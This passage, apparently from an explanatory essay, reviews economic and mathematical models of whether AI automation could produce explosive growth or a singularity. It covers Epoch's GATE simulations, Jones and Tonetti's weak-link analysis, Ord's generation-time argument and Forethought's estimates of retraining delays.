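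Only the weight on production does not depend on a disputed estimate of research productivity. It equals 1 because twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce about twice as much. Fully automating production is therefore enough to reach the threshold, and any contribution from automated research crosses it. This is why Trammell and Korinek regard the case for automating production as more robust, even though automating one task in hardware research has a much larger effect.

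### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues simulate the case in the bottom row of the table, with values matched to recent trends in AI progress, and find a singularity within six years. In their column, they describe the calibration as illustrative and back-of-the-envelope. It leaves out any slowdown from tasks that only people can do.

The date of the singularity also depends on the share of output invested in chips. An economy that invests less starts with fewer AI workers and takes longer over each round. The threshold condition doesn't depend on this share, because the number of chips can still grow in step with output if the share is constant. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the singularity may be many decades away, whatever the investment rate. So the result that "13% automation leads to explosive growth" is not evidence for "a singularity within six years".

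Forethought estimates a 50% chance of sustained acceleration from software research alone, rising to about 65% if AI also does the research into better chips, and to about 80% if AI and robots also produce the chips. These probabilities are judgements rather than outputs of the model of linked sectors, but their order follows from the model, because each wider loop includes the narrower ones and adds another positive term to the sum.

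The wider feedback loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but slower. Unlike a better training method, a better chip design improves only chips that haven't been made yet, and making many more of them requires new factories. According to 80,000 Hours, people who emphasize software tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasize chips and robots tend to expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The second group includes more economists.

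Robots matter here because AI that can only work on a computer would eventually run out of profitable work. Another chip would then earn less than it cost, and the loop would stop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if companies converted them. It also cites a result from the research group Epoch AI that, in a standard model, general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each would lead to growth of about 30% a year. A sceptic would mainly dispute the result's assumption that such robots can replace workers in general.

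### The race between automation and scarcity

All the figures so far from the linked-sector model rest on a convenient assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. If AI does 13% of tasks, 1% more AI workers add 0.13% to total labour, however many AI workers there already are. A thousandfold increase in their number multiplies total labour by about 2.5, and a further thousandfold increase does so again, so the tasks that only people can do never become a tighter limit.

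Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.5, and that AI workers start out exactly as plentiful in their 13% of tasks as people are in the rest. Even an unlimited number of AI workers could then raise total labour by only 15%, or by 32% if the people they replaced moved to the remaining tasks. The effect of adding more AI workers also shrinks quickly. After a tenfold increase in their number, if people stay in their original tasks, another 1% adds only about 0.015% to total labour, so the f in the threshold condition has in effect fallen from 13% to 1.5%. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening", and it can pull an economy that starts above the threshold back below it.

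New automation eases these bottlenecks. Each time AI learns another task, f rises, and people can concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain. The outcome depends on how fast AI takes over new tasks compared with how fast the remaining human tasks become scarce relative to everything else. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

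A simpler model that Trammell and Korinek review gives an idea of how fast automation would have to be for growth to keep accelerating. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, output quadruples each time the share of tasks that need people halves. If that share halved every ten years, output would grow by about 15% a year, which is very fast but constant. Growth would keep accelerating only if each halving took less time than the one before, or if AI took over the last tasks at some definite date.

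The economy can avoid the race if AI learns new tasks faster than companies can build machines to do them. People will then go on doing some tasks that AI could do, and human labour will be no scarcer than machine labour, because an extra machine can replace a person. Trammell and Korinek attribute this point to earlier work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Growth in this case depends on how fast companies can build machines, as it does when machines do everything.

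The bottleneck extension considerably weakens the headline result. Without bottlenecks, a fixed and fairly small amount of automation, 13%, is enough to produce an explosion. With them, automation must proceed fast enough, and may have to keep up that pace until people have almost nothing left to do. We can't estimate the pace of automation from past returns to research, because those measure how quickly researchers improved technologies, not how quickly AI could take over the tasks that people still do.

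### The GATE simulations

*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model with bottlenecks built in, describes an economy in which output pays for chips and for research into hardware and software. The model defines effective compute as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Some of it trains larger AI models, which can do more tasks, and some runs the "digital workers" that do them. Their work raises output, part of which funds the next round of investment.

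Each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. In one example, using 100 times as much compute to run a model improves its ability as much as using 10 times as much to train it.

In the model, faster expansion raises the cost of each unit added. For ordinary capital, if the adjustment parameter is four years, adding 10% to the stock within a year costs 20% more than the price of the equipment, and adding 50% costs twice that price. Chips have similar adjustment costs and also wear out quickly.

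AI does not automate research in *GATE*, unlike in the linked-sector model. Money pays for hardware and software research, and general technology stays constant. This omits one of the main ways AI could speed up growth, so the model may underestimate the acceleration. It also rules out a software intelligence explosion in any ordinary sense. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year. Any acceleration in the model must come from investment and production.

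In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more, and they conclude that economists overrate this effect.

A calculation with the model's default elasticity, about 0.6, suggests that even unlimited digital workers would raise total labour only about 2.5-fold if AI could do 30% of tasks and people moved to the rest. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in roughly five years. Growth would then fall back unless AI had learned to do more tasks in the meantime. In the simulation, AI does learn more tasks, because the model assumes that enough compute can automate any task. The result shows that partial automation can produce a burst of very fast growth, but whether the acceleration lasts depends on how quickly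 AI learns to do the remaining tasks.

The model's default numbers are not believable as forecasts. It predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch's researchers Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three frictions together, assuming that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors think there is a 50% chance automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and that workers who lose their tasks to AI never find others. Growth is then 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and it still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

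Other omissions could make the model's growth estimates too high or too low. The model leaves out possible shortages of training data and assumes that AI can replace people even in physical work without robots. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description for reasons like these. Its broad finding was that growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, a range that runs from a strong boom to unprecedented growth.

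The model conflicts most clearly with the evidence on investment. In the model, a single planner makes all the decisions for everyone's benefit and knows in advance what each amount of compute will achieve. In the default simulation, this planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Epoch AI put actual investment at the time closer to 0.2%. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly would be worth an enormous sum.

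Uncertainty and the limited rewards for research lower the planner's investment, but only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors may also fear regulation or heavy taxes, or may expect the future to resemble the past. They take the gap between the planner's investment and actual investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

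## The view that human decisions and other weak links slow growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* model assumes that enough computing power can automate any task. Charles Jones starts instead with a task that people still do despite gains in computing power. Computers can invert a matrix, a common step in statistics, very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones thinks AI may well speed up economic growth, but expects weak links such as these human decisions to delay most of the gain.

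Suppose a researcher spends nine hours in every ten on calculations and one hour deciding what to calculate. If the calculations took no time, the researcher could spend all ten hours on decisions and finish ten projects instead of one. Faster computing cannot raise output beyond that. The limit is less strict if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 0, for instance because fast computing lets the researcher test every hypothesis instead of choosing one.

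Economists often call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It also predicts that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to their doing much more than reading scans. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds in a formal model that partial automation can raise workers' income for the same reason.

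### A ceiling on the gains from partial automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied to AI the economist William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly, including many services, and overall growth comes to depend on them. Aghion and colleagues concluded that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

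Suppose σ is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. If every task starts at 1, output is 1. If machines then become infinitely productive at 90% of the tasks, the reciprocals for those tasks fall to 0, while the reciprocals for the other 10% stay at 1. The average reciprocal falls to 0.1, so output rises only to 10.

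Output can therefore rise at most tenfold if people stay where they are. If they all move to the remaining tasks, and do them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The average falls to 0.01 and output rises 100-fold.

For other values, the ceiling when everyone moves is

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that machines do. If people stay in their old tasks, the exponent is −σ/(1−σ) instead. The table gives the largest possible increase in output.

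| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, people stay | σ = 0.5, people move | σ = 0.2, people stay | σ = 0.2, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 3.2-fold | 316-fold |

AI could still have a large effect in the end despite weak links, because some of these ceilings are very high. A hundredfold rise in output would take more than 230 years at 2% growth a year. But weak links do mean that most of the effect comes from the last tasks to be automated. With σ at 0.5 and people free to move between tasks, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling fourfold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another hundredfold.

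Nobody can directly observe what share of all tasks a technology covers, so Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, restate the ceiling in terms of income. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, infinite productivity in those tasks multiplies GDP by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), provided nothing else changes. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, automating all of it perfectly would add 19% with σ at 0.3, 50% with σ at 0.5 and 238% with σ at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones's published article also gives 19%, for AI that replaces half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that result with σ at 0.2.

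"Provided nothing else changes" is a strong condition because it means that the displaced cognitive workers, half of the workforce by pay, find nothing else useful to do. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, with the stock of machines unchanged, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research. It is best read as the immediate gain from a given amount of automation, before the economy adjusts.

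### Conditions for an explosion

In theory, weak links do not rule out explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues, like Trammell and Korinek, find that growth keeps accelerating if machines do every task in production and technology keeps improving. But if technology improves only at a steady rate, there is no singularity.

Fully automated research can produce a singularity even if people still make all the goods, provided that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is below 1. That may be true for some kinds of software, but Jones and Tonetti use an estimate of 3 for the economy as a whole.

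With σ below 1, these results require AI to do every task. Partial automation is enough only if σ is at least 1. Suppose σ is 1, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5. Growth then explodes if 1% more ideas raise output by more than 0.5%. (The original proof of the general condition contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected.)

Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves only its own intelligence. In their equations, intelligence can reach infinity at a finite date while output hardly changes, because production needs physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. Output rises with intelligence only if the AI can also make the physical tasks far more productive.

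Weak links can remain even when no decisions are left to humans. Computers became roughly 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants became only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve. Researchers may also run short of good ideas, whether they are people or AI systems. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may solve a problem with the fishermen without changing what is in the pond.

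### Electricity and computers

The historical case for weak links begins with the fact that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all came into use during that time. Several of these inventions also automated parts of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate.

Earlier technologies also took a long time to have their full effect. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. The blog survival8 (2026), in an account of a talk by Jones, describes one reason. The weak link was the layout of steam-powered factories, which ran their machines from a single central shaft. Owners had to reorganise the whole building before they could benefit from putting a motor wherever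 they needed one.

Computers are the closest parallel to AI, since their price fell so far. If computing could easily replace other inputs, one would expect businesses to spend a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. It fell even though chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, which is what a σ below 1 predicts. The share can still rise for a while, as it did in the 1990s, when businesses find new uses for computers faster than the price falls.

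The record is good evidence that a technology can improve enormously at some tasks without speeding up growth. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might do every task, because no earlier invention came close to doing so. Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed from its steady 2% without these inventions, in which case AI could be the next one needed to maintain that rate.

### Measuring past automation

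Jones and Tonetti tried to quantify this history. Their data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail, and publishing, which includes software. In their model, firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less.

A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than a worker would have.

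Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic". The tool produced a long list of essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

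They also need to know which tasks firms automate first, and they assume that the next tasks automated use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People evolved to walk and see but not to solve complex mathematical problems, so those problems take them a lot of time and are comparatively easy to automate. If firms instead started with tasks that use little labour, the estimated advantage of machines would be smaller.

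Labour productivity in private business, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, the concentration of people on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1 points for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do their tasks. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital can't explain, rose by 1.2% a year, so better machines must have contributed about 1.3 points. Capital earned about 35% of income. Dividing the 1.3 points by that share, using unrounded figures, shows that machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

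In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put this minimum gap above 3 points in all six sectors, from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. In an earlier version from January, with σ at 0.5, they put the gap at 5 points or more. If the true rate of automation were only half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and become negative in software.

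Their other main result is that private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had improved at the same pace but taken over no more tasks after 1950. With σ at 0.1, the loss is still at least 57%. Most of the growth therefore came from using better machines for more tasks.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop when they model the future. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and research produces ideas. In the version that continues past trends, 1% more ideas make machines about 4.1% more productive and people 0.5% more productive. Machines become cheaper compared with workers, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Automation speeds up because each round makes the next group of tasks worth automating. Research uses the same inputs as the rest of the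 economy, so it benefits from automation to the same extent.

If AI continues past trends, this loop takes a very long time to matter. Growth in income per person starts at 2.0% a year and reaches 2.5% in 2075 in the March draft, or 2.6% in the slides that Jones presented in May. Growth approaches 3% a year around the end of the century. In 2075, income is about 15% higher than it would have been with constant growth. (The March draft gives a similar figure, 13%, for 2060, but its own growth rates would take until about 2075 to produce it.)

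In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Jones's slides call this "Moore's Law Everywhere". Growth rises from 4.7% a year to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income is more than three times as high as on the 2% path. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

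These dates call for caution because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at more than double its real rate, so the actual economy has been below this path from the beginning. The more useful result is that the model takes almost 40 years to reach its singularity, even with machines improving this fast in every industry.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If AI continues past trends, growth explodes in the first case. In the second, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the third, it climbs towards 19% a year. For the next 75 years, the three paths are indistinguishable in growth data.

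The 19% is fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, 1% a year, and Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95. At 0.90 long-run growth would be 9%, and at 1 or above it would explode. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.40 and growth did explode. Over the next few decades the two versions differ much less: in January, output was 4% above its initial trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a compatible result with a different model, in which firms automate by accumulating data. Full automation always comes slowly in the long run, but growth can still explode.

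So the slow start depends on the assumption that growth and automation begin at their historical rates, which the critics dispute. Which of these two values of σ is used makes little difference.

### The assumed pace of automation

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It argues that AI broke the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change.

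Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, or running a kindergarten class. The blog predicts that general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030, making AI more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. It interprets Jones's slower scenario as implying that such robots come in the 2040s or later. The blog accepts the model's structure and says that the same equations should produce the blog's forecast if given the blog's assumptions.

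Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that helps to compare the two sides:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. According to the blog, a later draft lowers σ to 0.2. With that σ and the historical x of 1.7%, Φ is about 0.9. Raising σ to 0.5 gives 1.3, while doubling x instead gives 1.6. So the blog is right to focus on the rate of automation, even though it attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ.

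The model can't predict whether robots will arrive in 2030. It ranks tasks by how suitable they are for machines, using a smooth curve fitted to the record since 1950. A machine that learned nearly all the remaining tasks within a few years would not fit that curve. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario only partly addresses this problem, because it makes machines improve faster but keeps the same ranking.

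The blog's evidence is also incomplete. It relies mainly on METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and asserts that the pattern extends to physical work. Jones's example of self-driving cars is evidence against this. Vehicles drove themselves across a desert in a 2005 competition held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, but more than 20 years later, self-driving cars are still changing everyday transport only gradually. However, the use of a car that handles most roads is delayed until it can handle the last difficult ones, whereas a robot that learned many kinds of work at once might not face the same delay in all of them.

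If the blog is right, weak links will still exist after 2030, but few will be human, and energy shortages will matter more. In that case, we could no longer use the elasticity between human and machine tasks to estimate how fast the economy can grow.

### What the model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure as well as its numbers. Coey was responding to an earlier version, which had no fast scenario. Coey says a growth economist would have recognised that version's basic parts ten years ago.

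In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. One objection is that real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. This would make automation faster than Jones and Tonetti predict, though it would help less with bottlenecks that have a physical cause or that involve tasks society prefers to leave to people.

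Coey also points out that the model has no separate loop for AI. Ideas about AI are part of the same stock as all other ideas, and they lead to more research only by first raising the output of the whole economy. Because the equations leave out a laboratory whose AI improves its own training method, the simulations are not evidence against a software intelligence explosion. They estimate how quickly automation would raise income. The general argument about weak links still applies inside a laboratory, where researchers' judgement may be the scarce input.

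AI might also change β and λ, which the March draft holds at 3 and 1 in both scenarios. Coey suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and direct their efforts better, which would raise λ. Lowering β from 3 to 2 would raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion even if automation otherwise followed past trends.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, which companies could build up through investment while the human workforce grows slowly. The model already contains something similar, because a good enough machine can fully replace a person within any one task. But it lacks a separate stock of digital workers that can grow much faster than ordinary machinery.

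Finally, Coey asks what happens if people and AI do the bottleneck tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines do each task. In their model, a better computer does not make a person better at a purely human task, although it can raise that person's wage by making the tasks around it cheaper. Suppose an AI adviser helps a researcher choose which matrix to invert. The model can include this only by dividing the choice into smaller tasks, or by letting people improve faster than the assumed 0.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by introspection, asking how much better today's college graduates would be than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. They think the difference is probably small. Because the comparison excludes computers, it leaves out the help that Coey has in mind.

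*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI that assists people instead of replacing them. In the model, productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that have few workers, so bottlenecks still matter.

The value of σ is uncertain for a similar reason. Jones and Tonetti take their 0.3 from a review of studies on how easily firms substitute capital for labour, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these are upper limits for σ, because firms in the real economy can also respond to higher wages by automating new tasks. But the estimates come from periods when machines could do little of the work that AI now does. AI that can offer a useful second opinion on which hypothesis to test might make human judgement easier to replace than it was then.

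## The view that the time each round takes limits the speed

In Jones's model, a slow human decision limits how much a research system can produce. The next round of improvement may also have to wait for that decision. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that whether AI could approach a singularity depends more on the length of each round than on the size of each improvement.

In smooth equations such as dA/dt = k · A^p, an improvement in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help them find the next one. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time.

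A smooth equation is a good approximation if rounds are short enough. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often can't hear such steps. A new AI model can take months to develop, which leaves room for only a small number of steps over a few years.

### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

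Suppose that every round takes a year, and that an AI with capability A adds A² to its capability each time. Starting from 1, its capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after five years. If the AI instead improves continuously, so that dA/dt = A², its capability reaches infinity after one year, when the AI that improves in rounds has reached 2.

The version with rounds never has a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Replacing A² with a faster-growing rule makes the numbers larger but still finite. There is also no singularity if round times vary but never fall below some minimum. Ord points out that this remains true when small improvements are released continuously, if today's progress depends on the AI that existed a fixed time ago.

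So a singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives two conditions that are necessary and together sufficient:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on add up to a finite total
- capability grows without limit as the rounds continue

The time each round takes can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on (1/n for round n), the total has no limit. It passes 10 years after 12,367 rounds and 20 years after about 272 million. If they take ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on (1/2ⁿ), the total never exceeds one year, so infinitely many rounds fit into that year. Solomonoff's model has a singularity because its doubling times shrink in this way.

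The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to capability A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in round n. But larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops. The first multiplies A by 2^A in each round and has generation times of 1/n. The second only adds 1/n to A in each round but has generation times of 1/n^1.01. Only the second has a singularity.

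The loop with a singularity is also by far the slower of the two for almost any practical purpose. If both start at 1 and the first round takes a year, the loop without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The loop with a singularity takes about 101 years to reach infinity, and it is still below 500 a year and a half before then. A singularity in a model is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over any period people could plan for.

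Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, capability grows about 310-fold in the first year and is finite at every later date. Even a growth rate that doubled every month would not produce a singularity, because the rate would have to become infinite by some date. Three months of data can't show whether it will. In the equation dA/dt = k · A^p, however, rising growth rates do imply a singularity, because they can rise only if p is above 1.

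Doubling times can be misleading for the same reason. In the example with one-year rounds and gains of A², the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to about 8, 4 and 2 months in the next three. It continues towards zero even though every round still takes a year.

### A human approval in every round

Suppose people must approve each new AI system before it can work on its successor. The AI's work takes 80 days in the first round and half as long in each round as in the one before, while approval always takes 10 days. The rounds then last 90, 50, 30, 20 and 15 days, approaching 10. Without approval, infinitely many rounds would fit into 160 days. Because each approval takes 10 days, a year can never hold more than about 36 rounds, and there is no singularity.

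Progress is still fast if each round raises capability by 50%, because 36.5 rounds a year then multiply it by about 2.7 million. The table shows the effect of longer approvals, assuming that the gain per round stays at 50%.

| Length of each approval | Time to complete 18 rounds (about a 1,500-fold gain) | Yearly growth once rounds are near their minimum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 160 days | singularity |
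| 10 days | 340 days | 2.7 million-fold |
| 30 days | 1.9 years | 139-fold |
| 90 days | 4.9 years | 5-fold |

The 10-day approval removes the singularity but only about doubles the time to a 1,500-fold gain. Even with 90-day approvals, capability grows fivefold a year. If A measures software efficiency, that is faster than the recent pace of one doubling about every eight months.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant gain. If ideas became harder to find and each round added only 5%, the 10-day approval would allow sixfold growth a year instead of 2.7 million-fold. But the approval limits only how often rounds happen, so a lab could let its AI do more work between approvals and make a larger improvement in each round.

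A waiting period alone is therefore a weak speed limit, and a government that wanted a reliable one would have to restrict the capability gains themselves. In a July 2026 interview, summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists a limit on yearly capability gains as one possible form of a moratorium. The summary also contrasts the present loop, in which thousands of researchers work alongside AI, with Yudkowsky's older picture of a program that rewrites its own code before anyone can intervene. The present loop gives people more chances to notice problems and respond.

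### From seconds to decades

The generation time depends on which part of an AI system the loop improves. An AI can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long initial training run on a large body of data, takes months to produce a better model. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest circuits on chips, could take decades to develop.

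Ord doubts that the fastest loops would determine the overall speed, even though they could run thousands of times while a new model is in training, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out, unless the model inside the scaffold also improves. The slower loops would then limit the speed. They could speed up too, but Ord thinks each would eventually reach a minimum duration, because some steps always take time.

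If each round still improves capability by the same percentage when generation times reach their minimum, Ord expects the following phases:

- People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
- Rounds can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

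Suppose that each round adds 50% to capability, that the first takes a year, and that each later round is 10% shorter than the one before until rounds last a month. Capability at first grows 50% a year. After about nine years and 24 rounds, it has risen almost 17,000-fold and is growing 130-fold a year, and its growth rate then stays constant. If rounds could keep shrinking, there would be a singularity in year ten. A model with a singularity would therefore match the first nine years perfectly but be badly wrong about the tenth.

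The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists other possible limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion could also stall because of flaws in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and the resulting AI would not necessarily be close to a perfect reasoner.

Ord's argument is a reason to think a singularity is less likely, but it is not a prediction of how fast AI will improve. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that theory is often little help in determining whether the doubling time would be a week or a decade. The shape of the curve may not matter much if capability levels off only slightly above its current level. Ord thinks an explosion is credible but unlikely, mainly because AI has yet to show that it can supply the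 major new ideas that may still be necessary.

### Shortening the training run

Training a leading model took about three months in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that this delay would not prevent progress from accelerating, because a lab can use some of its progress to shorten training. If a discovery halves the computing power that training requires, the lab can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

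In Forethought's central estimate, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the lab must also halve its training time, which uses up a sixth doubling. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the one before, instead of 87%. If the first takes a month, the singularity comes after 9.2 months instead of 7.7, about 20% later. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, and the singularity comes after 3.4 months instead of 2.

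These figures assume that labs have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. If full automation arrives suddenly, the training run might still take three months when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Forethought modeled this case in a simple spreadsheet. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
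|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The bottom row is so fast partly because software there initially doubles every two weeks, versus every five or six weeks in the other rows. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

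The spreadsheet favors a fast explosion by treating training as a continuous process that steadily improves a single system, so the AI researchers never have to wait for a finished model. It can reach infinity only because it has no minimum generation time. A real lab would need almost seven doublings of efficiency, all used for speed, to cut a 100-day training run to one day on the same chips. It would also have to divide the work among its chips well enough to finish sooner. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if this proves impossible.

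Two other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The 20% estimate assumes that research stops while a model is training, but the two overlap. Both calculations also leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, tools and ways to run a finished model. Forethought thinks these could allow a very fast explosion if they are large enough. Ord expects the gains from such short loops to run out early, and this is his largest disagreement with Forethought.

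### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. σ is the percentage by which the same improvement makes further progress harder. If a is 0.6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, then R is 1.2, and small improvements lead to larger ones. If χ drops to 0.4, R falls to 0.96 and the effects of small improvements fade.

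This R differs from the returns to research, r, but its threshold plays a similar role. R is also closely related to the elasticity condition of Cunningham and colleagues. By their rough calculation, the feedback loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

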